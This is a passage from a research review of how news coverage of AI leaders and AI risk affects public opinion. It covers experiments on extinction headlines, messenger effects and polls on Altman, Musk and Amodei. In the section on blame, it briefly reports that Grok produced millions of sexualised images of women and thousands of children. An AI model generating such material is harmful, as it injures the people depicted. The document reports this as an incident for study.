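Researchers usually call this kind of election news strategic coverage. It concentrates on politicians' tactics for winning support and on their standing in the polls. *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021) combined 54 findings from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents in total. Such a meta-analysis needs a common scale, because one study may have used a ten-question quiz and another a five-point rating. The paper reports Cohen's d:

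d = (average with strategic coverage − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Strategic coverage reduced people's knowledge of political substance (d = −0.31) and increased their cynicism about politics (d = 0.32). The loss of knowledge would be a little under one point on a quiz where scores had a standard deviation of three points. This effect is modest for one person but could matter across a whole campaign. People also judged strategic news items less favourably (d = −0.22). This partly supports Roth on trust, although disliking an article is different from distrusting the newspaper that printed it. There was no evidence that strategic coverage reduced political participation.

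Studies differ on who is affected by strategy news, which average effects do not show. Two experiments in *Media in the game of politics* (2008) found that strategy news made people more cynical than issue news did, and that people who knew more about politics reacted more strongly to some kinds of strategy news. *A mixed report* (2012), which tested 451 people aged 18 to 25, found that strategy news made the less knowledgeable participants cynical but also mobilised them, as all news did. These results do not settle which voters strategy news makes cynical, so they are a weak basis for predicting its effect on readers of technology news.

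The loss of knowledge seems the effect most likely to carry over. Space in an article is limited, and readers cannot learn about the nonprofit's powers from one that uses that space for Musk's odds of winning. The effect should be smaller where reporters cover the contest alongside the explanation instead of in place of it, as Bay City News did with the jackass trophy.

The concern about cynicism is harder to apply from elections to AI companies. Election researchers worry about cynicism because democracy needs citizens willing to believe that some politicians mean what they say. Company leaders also ask for trust, but the public did not choose them and cannot vote them out. Musk warned of extinction while building a competing AI company, and OpenAI's leaders spoke of humanity while their company's value rose into the hundreds of billions. Some suspicion of both is reasonable, and readers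 who become suspicious because of the news may be better informed.

The race is also more relevant to the subject in AI than in elections. Voters can't learn from polls whether a health policy would work, but competition is one of the leading explanations of the danger of AI, as it was in Russell's testimony. A story about the race can therefore offer a structural explanation if it describes what competition makes companies do, such as shorten their safety tests. If it only reports who is ahead, it has the same weakness as a story about polls. Coders who placed every mention of a race under "contest frame" would fail to separate these two kinds of story.

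Study designs from election research would suit this problem. *Cynics all around* (2013) related changes in cynicism to election coverage by combining a content analysis of 48,892 news items with a survey that questioned 22,791 people in 21 countries twice. The Oakland verdict would allow a simpler test. Researchers could give some people a report that Altman had beaten Musk and others a report that Musk had sued too late, then ask everyone whether the court had decided that OpenAI kept its promises.

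## Experiments on how risk stories change readers' views

The direct test of audience displacement would be to give some readers a personal account of an AI event and others an institutional account of the same event. No published experiment seems to have done this. Researchers have instead varied which risk a story describes, whether it describes AI in human terms, and who delivers the message, and they have mostly measured how worried people are rather than what they understand. Their results still show how far a short text can move opinion and whether concern about one risk lowers concern about another.

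### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics such as Timnit Gebru have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

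Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups.

Chance decided who read what. In ordinary life, people who read about extinction may be more worried to begin with than people who don't, so a simple comparison would mix up the effect of reading with the reasons for reading. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including their politics and what they have read before. Researchers can then estimate the effect by subtraction:

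effect = average answer of those who saw the headlines − average answer of those who saw none

The groups will still differ a little by chance, but less as they get larger. The result reflects the combined effect of everything a group received. If the extinction headlines had mentioned famous scientists more often than the other headlines did, researchers could not have separated the effect of the scientists from that of the subject by comparing the groups.

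Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be answering it with both likelihood and impact in mind, so they asked about those separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third. These were the effects of the extinction headlines:

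| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
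| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted the p-values upwards because, with that many tests, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

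The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Narrowly missing the 0.05 threshold is a weak reason to dismiss the fall. A stronger reason to doubt it is that it disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. The unadjusted p-value there (0.45) implies that the true effect probably lay between about −0.2 and +0.4. The headlines may still distract readers slightly from present harms, but an effect as large as in the second experiment is unlikely.

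People were also more concerned about present harms from the start. In the third experiment, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so, though they expected the impact to be about equal. Reading about extinction did not reverse this order.

Supporters of existential risk warnings welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim is untrue. It adds that Hoes could hardly have been biased towards this finding, since she had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" on social media. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks did not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

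Her wording is the better summary, because people can report more worry about every risk at once on a rating scale, but their attention is more limited. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to move another story inside, and a minister who spends the morning on extinction has less time for bias in welfare software. The newspaper's readers see an extinction story instead of another story, whereas the table compares people who saw extinction headlines with people who saw none.

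The experiments provide even less evidence about coverage of leaders. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk, but did not compare headlines that named Musk or Hinton with headlines that left them out. They also measured concern, which people can feel without understanding the risk.

Concern may not lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about risks to jobs and to children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers wrote as campaigners looking for an effective message, but they also want to reduce existential risk, so the result was not the most convenient one for them. It is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since a headline can make extinction seem more possible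 without making readers want to act.

### What happened outside the experiments

Before these experiments, people who doubted the distraction claim had to rely on events after the warnings of spring 2023. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, even though extinction had been in the headlines for months. Google searches for critics of present harms, such as Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker, did not fall. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then.

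Some evidence pointed the other way. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Interest in all AI topics was also growing quickly after the release of ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the focus on existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments avoid this problem, but they use five headlines in place of months of news.

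Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at search data and found a different pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. These personal stories were about victims rather than leaders. People seem to have responded to them by looking for an institutional remedy, contrary to what Iyengar's experiments on poverty would suggest. The timing cannot prove that the stories caused the searches, and a search for "AI regulation" does not show what the person wanted to know.

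### How far one reading session can move opinion

In early 2026, a team led from New York University tested whether reading about AI in human terms changes how people think about it (Hou, Hao and colleagues, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*). They gave American participants seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. The excerpts on each subject came in two versions with the same substance but different wording. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understood how the models "think", while others read that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

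Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm. They also said whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers such as doctors and teachers, how well testing could make it safe, and whether it was good for society. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 of 900 responses.

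They analysed the answers with Bayes factors:

BF = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times more probable if there is an effect than if there is none, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. Bayes factors suit this question because an ordinary significance test cannot distinguish good evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

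A fifth group of 97 people read a "doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Hou and colleagues included it to check whether their method could detect a change in views. It detected a shift towards a less favourable view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of 147,324. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change, but evidence this strong from only 97 readers implies that the change was large compared with the variation between people.

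After reading the packet, readers were less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37), but the evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users or developers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, which is surprising because the packet included several pages on catastrophe. Readers can apparently think worse of a technology without changing their minds about who should be held responsible for it. However, the ranking did not include governments, boards or named chief executives.

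Hou and colleagues compared the doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, not with those of people who read the neutral packets. This matters little for the question about society. But readers got different questions about testing before and after the packet, so the change in questions may explain some of their apparent loss of confidence.

The experiment suggests that in coverage of AI leaders, what a text says matters more than its style. Personality-centred coverage may still be harmful, because describing a machine as if it were a person is different from explaining an event through Altman's character, and a profile usually differs from an institutional report in substance as well as style.

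### An evening at Harvard

Participants in these experiments were paid and read a text alone. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard Nate Soares speak in person at a Harvard book talk. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

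For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people whose two sets of answers they could match.

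That figure makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each band. The median can therefore jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one band. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the participants gave the same answer both times. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

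| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Two people account for the fall among experts. The larger change among newcomers is more believable, because all the groups started with similar estimates and someone who already knows an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience, but nobody tested whether they could now explain the argument.

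People who choose to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die are not typical of the public. Before the talk, this audience's median estimate was already ten times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded. At Harvard, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. A talk might change the views of a more sceptical audience less, or it might change them more because fewer people would already have made up their minds.

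There was also no control group. Opinions about extinction probably don't shift by six points in an hour, so the event likely had some effect. But people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree, even in an anonymous poll, and those who answer the same question twice may guess what the organisers hope to see. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the survey. A control group at a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change on a second asking, but not how much of the remaining change came from feeling obliged to agree with the speaker.

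The survey also cannot show whether it mattered that the speaker was Soares, because everyone heard him make the same case. Although the event was built around one person, it consisted largely of technical argument.

### Who delivers the warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, has tested real news items, some of which featured famous people. In December 2022 it showed 500 American and Dutch participants one of ten articles or videos and asked them, before and after, how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. According to its *Paper Summary*, the average answer rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. The rise in percentage points was similar to the one at Harvard, but from a much lower starting point. Another copy of the *Paper Summary* lists a video of Musk titled "I Tried To Warn You" among the items. The experiment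 did not include a version of the video without Musk for comparison.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven items and 350 Americans in April 2023. Its paper *AI X-risk in the News* reports the share of people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. This share was 52 per cent for an item from The Economist, 48 per cent for items from CNBC, CNN and Time, and about 30 per cent for two from Fox News. The Observatory thought trust in the outlets explained much of the difference. It added that well-known people or professors appeared in the CNBC, CNN and Time items and may have made them more effective.

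The results give that idea little support. The Economist item did best, and it is not among the items listed as featuring such people. Two Time articles raised the average estimate by about 11 points, for one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, and about 4 points, for the other, so the outlet cannot be the whole explanation. Only 50 people saw each item, so The Economist's 4-point lead amounts to two people. The items also differed in length, format and argument, any of which could account for the gaps.

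Clearer evidence comes from an experiment that kept the message the same and changed only the messenger. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a positive or negative text about AI and the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read neither text. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5.

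The negative text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points respectively. The content of the message therefore changed the rating by 20 to 30 points, and the choice of messenger altered that effect by two points at most. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger made a clear difference to only one, a preference for refrigerators with AI.

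This result conflicts with whom people say they trust. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), American adults named university researchers among the sources they would trust for guidance on AI safety. But the two messengers in the experiment were fairly similar, since the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings and neither messenger was famous. Readers may react similarly to an unnamed scientist and a news outlet but differently to Hinton, whose career gives them a reason to listen, or to Altman, who has a company to protect.

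Other researchers have compared a wider range of sources. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied the content and source of messages in a representative American survey on racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. Neither description gives results. Zhang measured trust, credibility and fear, and Mitts and Raviv measured support for regulation, so neither experiment tests whether readers understand a risk better when they hear about it from a particular source.

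### Leaders as partisan cues

Readers can also infer from a famous name which political side a claim belongs to. Americans often judge a claim partly by which party seems to be behind it, and AI company leaders have become more visible in politics. Readers who know Musk as an ally of Donald Trump might therefore accept or reject a warning from him without considering his reasons.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the closest experiment on this. In December 2025 and January 2026, it had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT. Each participant held a view that most economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth, and ChatGPT tried to change it. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the opposing party. Others read the same claim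 along with information about Altman's possible political ties, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Trump for Democrats, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about data and by 0.86 after the version with Altman, so the warnings made ChatGPT 23 and 28 per cent less persuasive, respectively. With no warning, 34.4 per cent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 per cent after the Altman version. People who had seen that version also wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped listening.

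Altman seems to have added little. The difference between the two warnings was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero given the margins of error that DiGiuseppe and Robison report. The first warning may already have persuaded most of the people the photograph would have persuaded. People who see Altman in the news without any claim about training data could react more strongly to him, but no group in this experiment saw only the photograph.

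It also concerned economics, not AI risk, and nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with Musk. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the November 2024 election. It offers three speculative explanations: Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats, Republicans may have liked the technology's commercial success, or people may be keener on a technology when their own party is about to take power.

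### Comparing a personal and an institutional story

Researchers comparing the two kinds of story first have to decide what to keep the same. They could write two reports of OpenAI's September 2026 pause with identical facts, one opening with Altman's motives and the other with the board committee's powers. Any difference in readers' answers would then come from emphasis. An experiment with real stories, which contain different facts, would measure what readers actually miss, but researchers could not tell how much of this was due to emphasis.

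Cost should not be much of an obstacle. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

An experiment would need about 170 people per group to detect a loss of knowledge as large as the one in the research on strategic election coverage (Cohen's d = 0.31). To detect an effect of 0.1, it would need 1,600 per group, or 3,200 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

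Experiments can misjudge how much a story teaches the public, because participants read what they are given, while people at home choose what to read. Suppose a news site offers 100 people a story about Altman and another 100 a story about the safety committee. If 30 open the first and learn one useful fact each, and 10 open the second and learn two each, readers have learned 30 facts from the Altman story and 20 from the committee story. An experiment that made everyone read to the end would find that the committee story taught each reader twice as much. Researchers can allow for this by letting some participants choose from a page of headlines and assigning stories to the rest at random.

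## What the public knows and thinks about AI company leaders

Experimenters can show a story about Sam Altman to anyone they recruit, but outside an experiment, people can explain events at OpenAI through his character only if they know who he is. In April 2026, nearly a third of Americans said they did not know who he was. Pollsters have measured whether people recognise AI leaders, how much they like them, whether they trust them to behave well and, less often, whether they blame them for harm, but these questions don't measure understanding of AI risk.

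### Who has heard of them

From 21 to 23 April 2026, a few days before Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman came to trial, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults for their opinions of various technology executives. Its short reports on the results included *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) and, on the head of the chip company Nvidia, *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026). The report on Musk was instead titled *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026).

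| | Not familiar | Neither favourable nor unfavourable | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2% | 16% | 34% | 47% |
| Sam Altman | 31% | 24% | 18% | 28% |
| Jensen Huang | 45% | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Dario Amodei | 50% | 24% | 12% | 13% |

Fewer than half of the adults had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of Altman, and only about a quarter had one of Amodei.

Even these figures may overstate how many people know the two men. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 2,187 registered voters saw a list of companies and picked the ones they had heard of. Only 47 per cent had heard of Anthropic, and probably no more than that know its chief executive. Some of those who felt neutral about Amodei may therefore not have known who he was, especially as Verasight gave his company's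 name beside his own. YouGov's *Sam Altman* page separately reports that 57 per cent of people have heard of him, well below the 69 per cent that Verasight's answers imply.

People know AI products better than they know the people who sell them. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 per cent of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT. Ticking a product on a list is easier than giving an opinion of a person, and the two surveys had different samples, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points. A leader's fame does not necessarily make his products well known. Almost everyone knows Musk, but only 51 per cent had heard of his chatbot, Grok, the same share as had heard of Anthropic's Claude. In Alvarez and colleagues' survey, 15 per cent of voters had heard of xAI, which developed Grok.

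These results bear on the third link in the displacement claim, that audiences adopt the personal explanations they find in the news. People who do not know who Altman is cannot explain AI through his ambition or honesty, so at most 69 per cent of American adults could have done so in April 2026. At most half could have explained it through Amodei's character. The true shares are probably much lower, because most people who know a leader's name do not use that person's character to explain AI.

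Almost everyone has heard of Musk, but what they know about him may have little to do with AI. When YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 adults in January which terms on a list described him, 67 per cent chose "rich" and 36 per cent "corrupt", though none of the terms on the list concerned AI.

Low recognition does not rule out audience displacement. People who read a lot of AI news are more likely than others to know of Altman, and the coverage could affect them most. A story can also reach readers who have never heard of him, and they may soon forget his name but keep the impression that vain billionaires run the AI companies. People who don't know of Altman don't necessarily have a better explanation either, since many of them have probably never heard of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

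### "No opinion" and "not familiar"

An earlier poll suggests that even fewer people knew Altman. Morning Consult conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) in December 2025 for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies and released the results in January 2026. When asked about Altman, 44 per cent of the 1,800 registered voters polled chose "Don't know/No opinion", compared with 18 per cent for Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

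Polls by Morning Consult and Verasight cannot be compared to show whether Altman had become better known by April, because they offered different answers to different samples. Morning Consult's 44 per cent includes both voters who had never heard of him and those who knew about him but had not made up their minds. Verasight's 31 per cent in April covers only people who did not know him. Its nearest equivalents to Morning Consult's two groups add up to 55 per cent, which would suggest that he had become more obscure.

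A poll that counts people who have never heard of someone as having "no opinion" can hide differences in how well known two people are. In Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,012 likely voters, 47 per cent had no opinion of Ben Shapiro and 47 per cent had none of Candace Owens, both conservative commentators. Those totals include the 19 per cent who had never heard of Shapiro and the 27 per cent who had never heard of Owens.

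Polls also disagree about how many people dislike Altman. Tech Oversight had commissioned an earlier poll from a different company, Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), with much worse results for him:

| When and whom | Favourable | Unfavourable | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, 541 registered voters | 14% | 50% | 36% not sure |
| December 2025, 1,800 registered voters | 26% | 30% | 44% don't know or no opinion |
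| April 2026, 2,000 adults | 18% | 28% | 24% neither, 31% not familiar |

It is unlikely that a fifth of American voters stopped disliking Altman between June and December. The difference is also too large to be chance, since a sample of 541 has a margin of error of about four points. Some of it may come from Public Policy Polling's method. The firm reached people by text message and landline, and asked about Altman only after asking about four other "executives of big tech companies", each of whom was disliked by more people than liked him or her.

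Trends are more reliable when they come from one pollster asking the same question over time. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) shows Musk's favourable ratings falling from 46 per cent in November 2024 to 42 per cent in June 2026, a small change given that he held a prominent post in Donald Trump's government during that period.

Campaigners can mix up these measures when they publicise a poll. Tech Oversight (2025) announced that half of Americans "disapprove" of Altman, but the pollster had asked whether people viewed him favourably. Approval usually concerns how well someone does a job, and people can dislike someone without having a view on that. Tech Oversight had better evidence for its claim that Americans did not trust technology executives to make policy. Only 7 per cent of the voters polled most trusted executives, rather than the federal or state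 governments, to decide technology policy, though 41 per cent were not sure.

### Trust

In August 2026 CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab published a survey that asked young Americans whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. The sample was 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. At least 65 per cent distrusted each of the nine, TechSpot reported. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 per cent, followed by Altman (31 per cent), Musk (30 per cent) and Zuckerberg (29 per cent). Sundar Pichai of Google had 26 per cent and Amodei 24 per cent. The two least trusted were Peter Thiel (21 per cent) and Alex Karp (19 per cent), the chairman and chief executive of Palantir, which supplies data systems to the American military and immigration authorities.

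People can like an AI company leader and still not trust him with a dangerous technology, though *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) treated this distrust as hatred. In Verasight's April survey, more adults liked Huang than disliked him, yet about 70 per cent of the young people in the CNBC poll distrusted him on AI.

The shares for trust and distrust add up to about 100 per cent for each leader, so people who had never heard of Amodei apparently had no way to say so. Most of them probably chose "don't trust". If half of the young people had never heard of him, as in Verasight's sample of all adults, and everyone in that half chose "don't trust", the 24 per cent who trusted him would be nearly half of those who knew who he was. For Musk, whom almost everybody knows, the same calculation gives about 31 per cent.

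This is probably too favourable to Amodei, because young adults seem to know the AI companies slightly better than older adults do. In Verasight's June survey, 59 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 had heard of Claude, compared with 51 per cent of all adults. Still, the CNBC results do not show that people who know both men trust Musk more than Amodei.

Many people say they don't know enough to answer when a poll gives them that option. In June, Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the US government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, but 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Pollsters can also ask about AI leaders as a group, as Quinnipiac University did in September 2026.

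According to Common Dreams (2026), Amodei attributed the public's negative view of AI to a crisis of trust, writing that ordinary people distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that "go back decades". This explanation suits him because it dates the problem to before Anthropic existed, but the CNBC poll gives it some support. Distrust ranged only from 65 to 81 per cent across nine men with very different careers and degrees of fame, which is what one would expect if many young people were judging technology executives as a class. If so, stories about any one leader's character may have had little effect on the result.

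Most of the young people in the CNBC poll also wanted an institution to set the rules for AI. Forty per cent preferred the federal government and 36 per cent an independent expert body, while only 8 per cent wanted no regulation.

People may also accept a leader's warning without trusting him to act on it. Slingshot Strategies, a political consultancy, recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). The firm told them that Musk had called AI an existential risk and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether they trusted him to manage the risks. The warnings impressed many, but a majority did not trust him, and several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about.

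### The partisan gap

Republicans and Democrats have come to disagree about some AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was 1 point in 2026. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

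Company leaders' politics could explain the gap, and Musk is the best evidence that their politics can matter. Early in 2025, when he was working for Trump, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 54 per cent of adults had an unfavourable view of him, and TechSpot (2025) reported that Republicans liked him more than others did. That May, *Tesla brand damage revealed* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that consumers ranked Tesla near the bottom for ethics and character. Echelon Insights (2026) suggested that Musk's activism had made Kamala Harris's voters less favourable towards electric vehicles in general, though the pollster was guessing at the cause.

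Altman and Huang are much less famous. If 45 per cent of adults do not know who Huang is, his politics are unlikely to be the main reason for Nvidia's widening gap. Probably even fewer people could name the head of TikTok. Altman's politics could still affect OpenAI's score, because strong reactions from people who know who he is would move each party's average.

Axios suggests other causes. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured Republicans. More Democrats than Republicans (40 per cent against 32 per cent) expect AI to harm their careers and wages, and younger voters, who lean Democratic, fear for entry-level jobs. The Washington Times (2026) attributes some of OpenAI's unpopularity to its pursuit of profit. This could explain OpenAI's low rank, but it would explain the partisan gap only if Democrats minded the pursuit of profit more than Republicans did.

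A general disagreement about AI between Democrats and Republicans is probably not the whole cause. In YouGov's January poll, 48 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans expected AI to have negative effects on society, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The narrow partisan gap in Anthropic's ratings is also hard to explain. The company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, which might have led Democrats to rate it much higher than Republicans did. Democrats were also more aware of the company, by 20 points in the survey by Alvarez and colleagues. Perhaps the refusal won over Democrats who would otherwise have disliked Anthropic as much as other AI companies. People could admire that decision without knowing who ran the company. When Slingshot Strategies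 described the refusal without mentioning Amodei, people from both parties praised it.

Pollsters could test the effect of Altman's politics by comparing the partisan gap among people who know who he is with the gap among people who don't. If his politics matter much, the gap should be wider among those who know who he is. Pollsters would also have to control for how closely people follow political news, since those who follow it most are more likely to know both who Altman is and which party favours the AI industry.

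### Blame

Slingshot Strategies also asked people how they felt about an incident in which Grok created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. The most common response, from 34 per cent, was outrage and disgust, and 13 per cent had not heard of the incident. Many people blamed Musk personally, but Slingshot does not give a figure.

Slingshot had made that answer easy to give, because it had just asked people what they thought of Musk owning Grok, and in the question about the images it called Grok "Elon Musk's artificial intelligence chatbot". Someone who might otherwise have blamed xAI, the users who requested the pictures or the lack of a law against such pictures had just heard Musk's name several times. One woman blamed both Musk and the company, and wanted to jail "Elon Musk, all of them, this whole company".

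Blaming Musk may also be correct, depending on who decided what Grok could draw, who knew about the images and whether another owner would have stopped them sooner. Slingshot's question covered none of this, so the answers show how angry people were but not whether they understood how the images came about.

When Slingshot Strategies asked people how they felt about AI, their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. The first is an institutional concern, and people raised it without being prompted. Asked about AI companies, a 75-year-old woman gave a structural explanation, saying that the pursuit of profit could lead them to cut safety short. Slingshot chose which answers to quote and does not say how many were like hers. Still, these responses are some evidence that coverage of leaders has not stopped people from thinking of other explanations.

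In June, Verasight asked people what had made their finances better or worse. Twenty-five per cent said AI companies had made their finances worse, while 58 per cent said Trump's policies had and 22 per cent said their own decisions had. Verasight did not ask about Altman or any other executive, so the answers cannot show whether people would blame a leader more readily than his company.

In the same survey, 43 per cent of people thought that AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, by favouring established firms and blocking competition, and 9 per cent thought the main purpose was to protect the public. The first answer explains the companies' behaviour by their commercial interests rather than anybody's character. But Verasight had written that answer for respondents, and fewer would probably have come up with it themselves.

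In its June survey, Verasight also tested how a famous name affects support for a policy. It asked half of the sample about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to transfer 50 per cent of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and the other half about the same proposal from "a Senator". Support was 64 per cent with his name and 69 per cent without it, a difference about as large as its margin of error. Slingshot could have used the same method, describing Grok's images to half of its respondents without mentioning Musk and comparing how many in each half blamed him.

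## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and the polls that followed

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Newspapers and broadcasters led their coverage with the heads of the AI companies, although in April half of Americans had not known who Amodei was. By the end of September, five polling organisations had asked Americans about AI and its dangers, so there is unusually good evidence of what people thought just after this burst of coverage.

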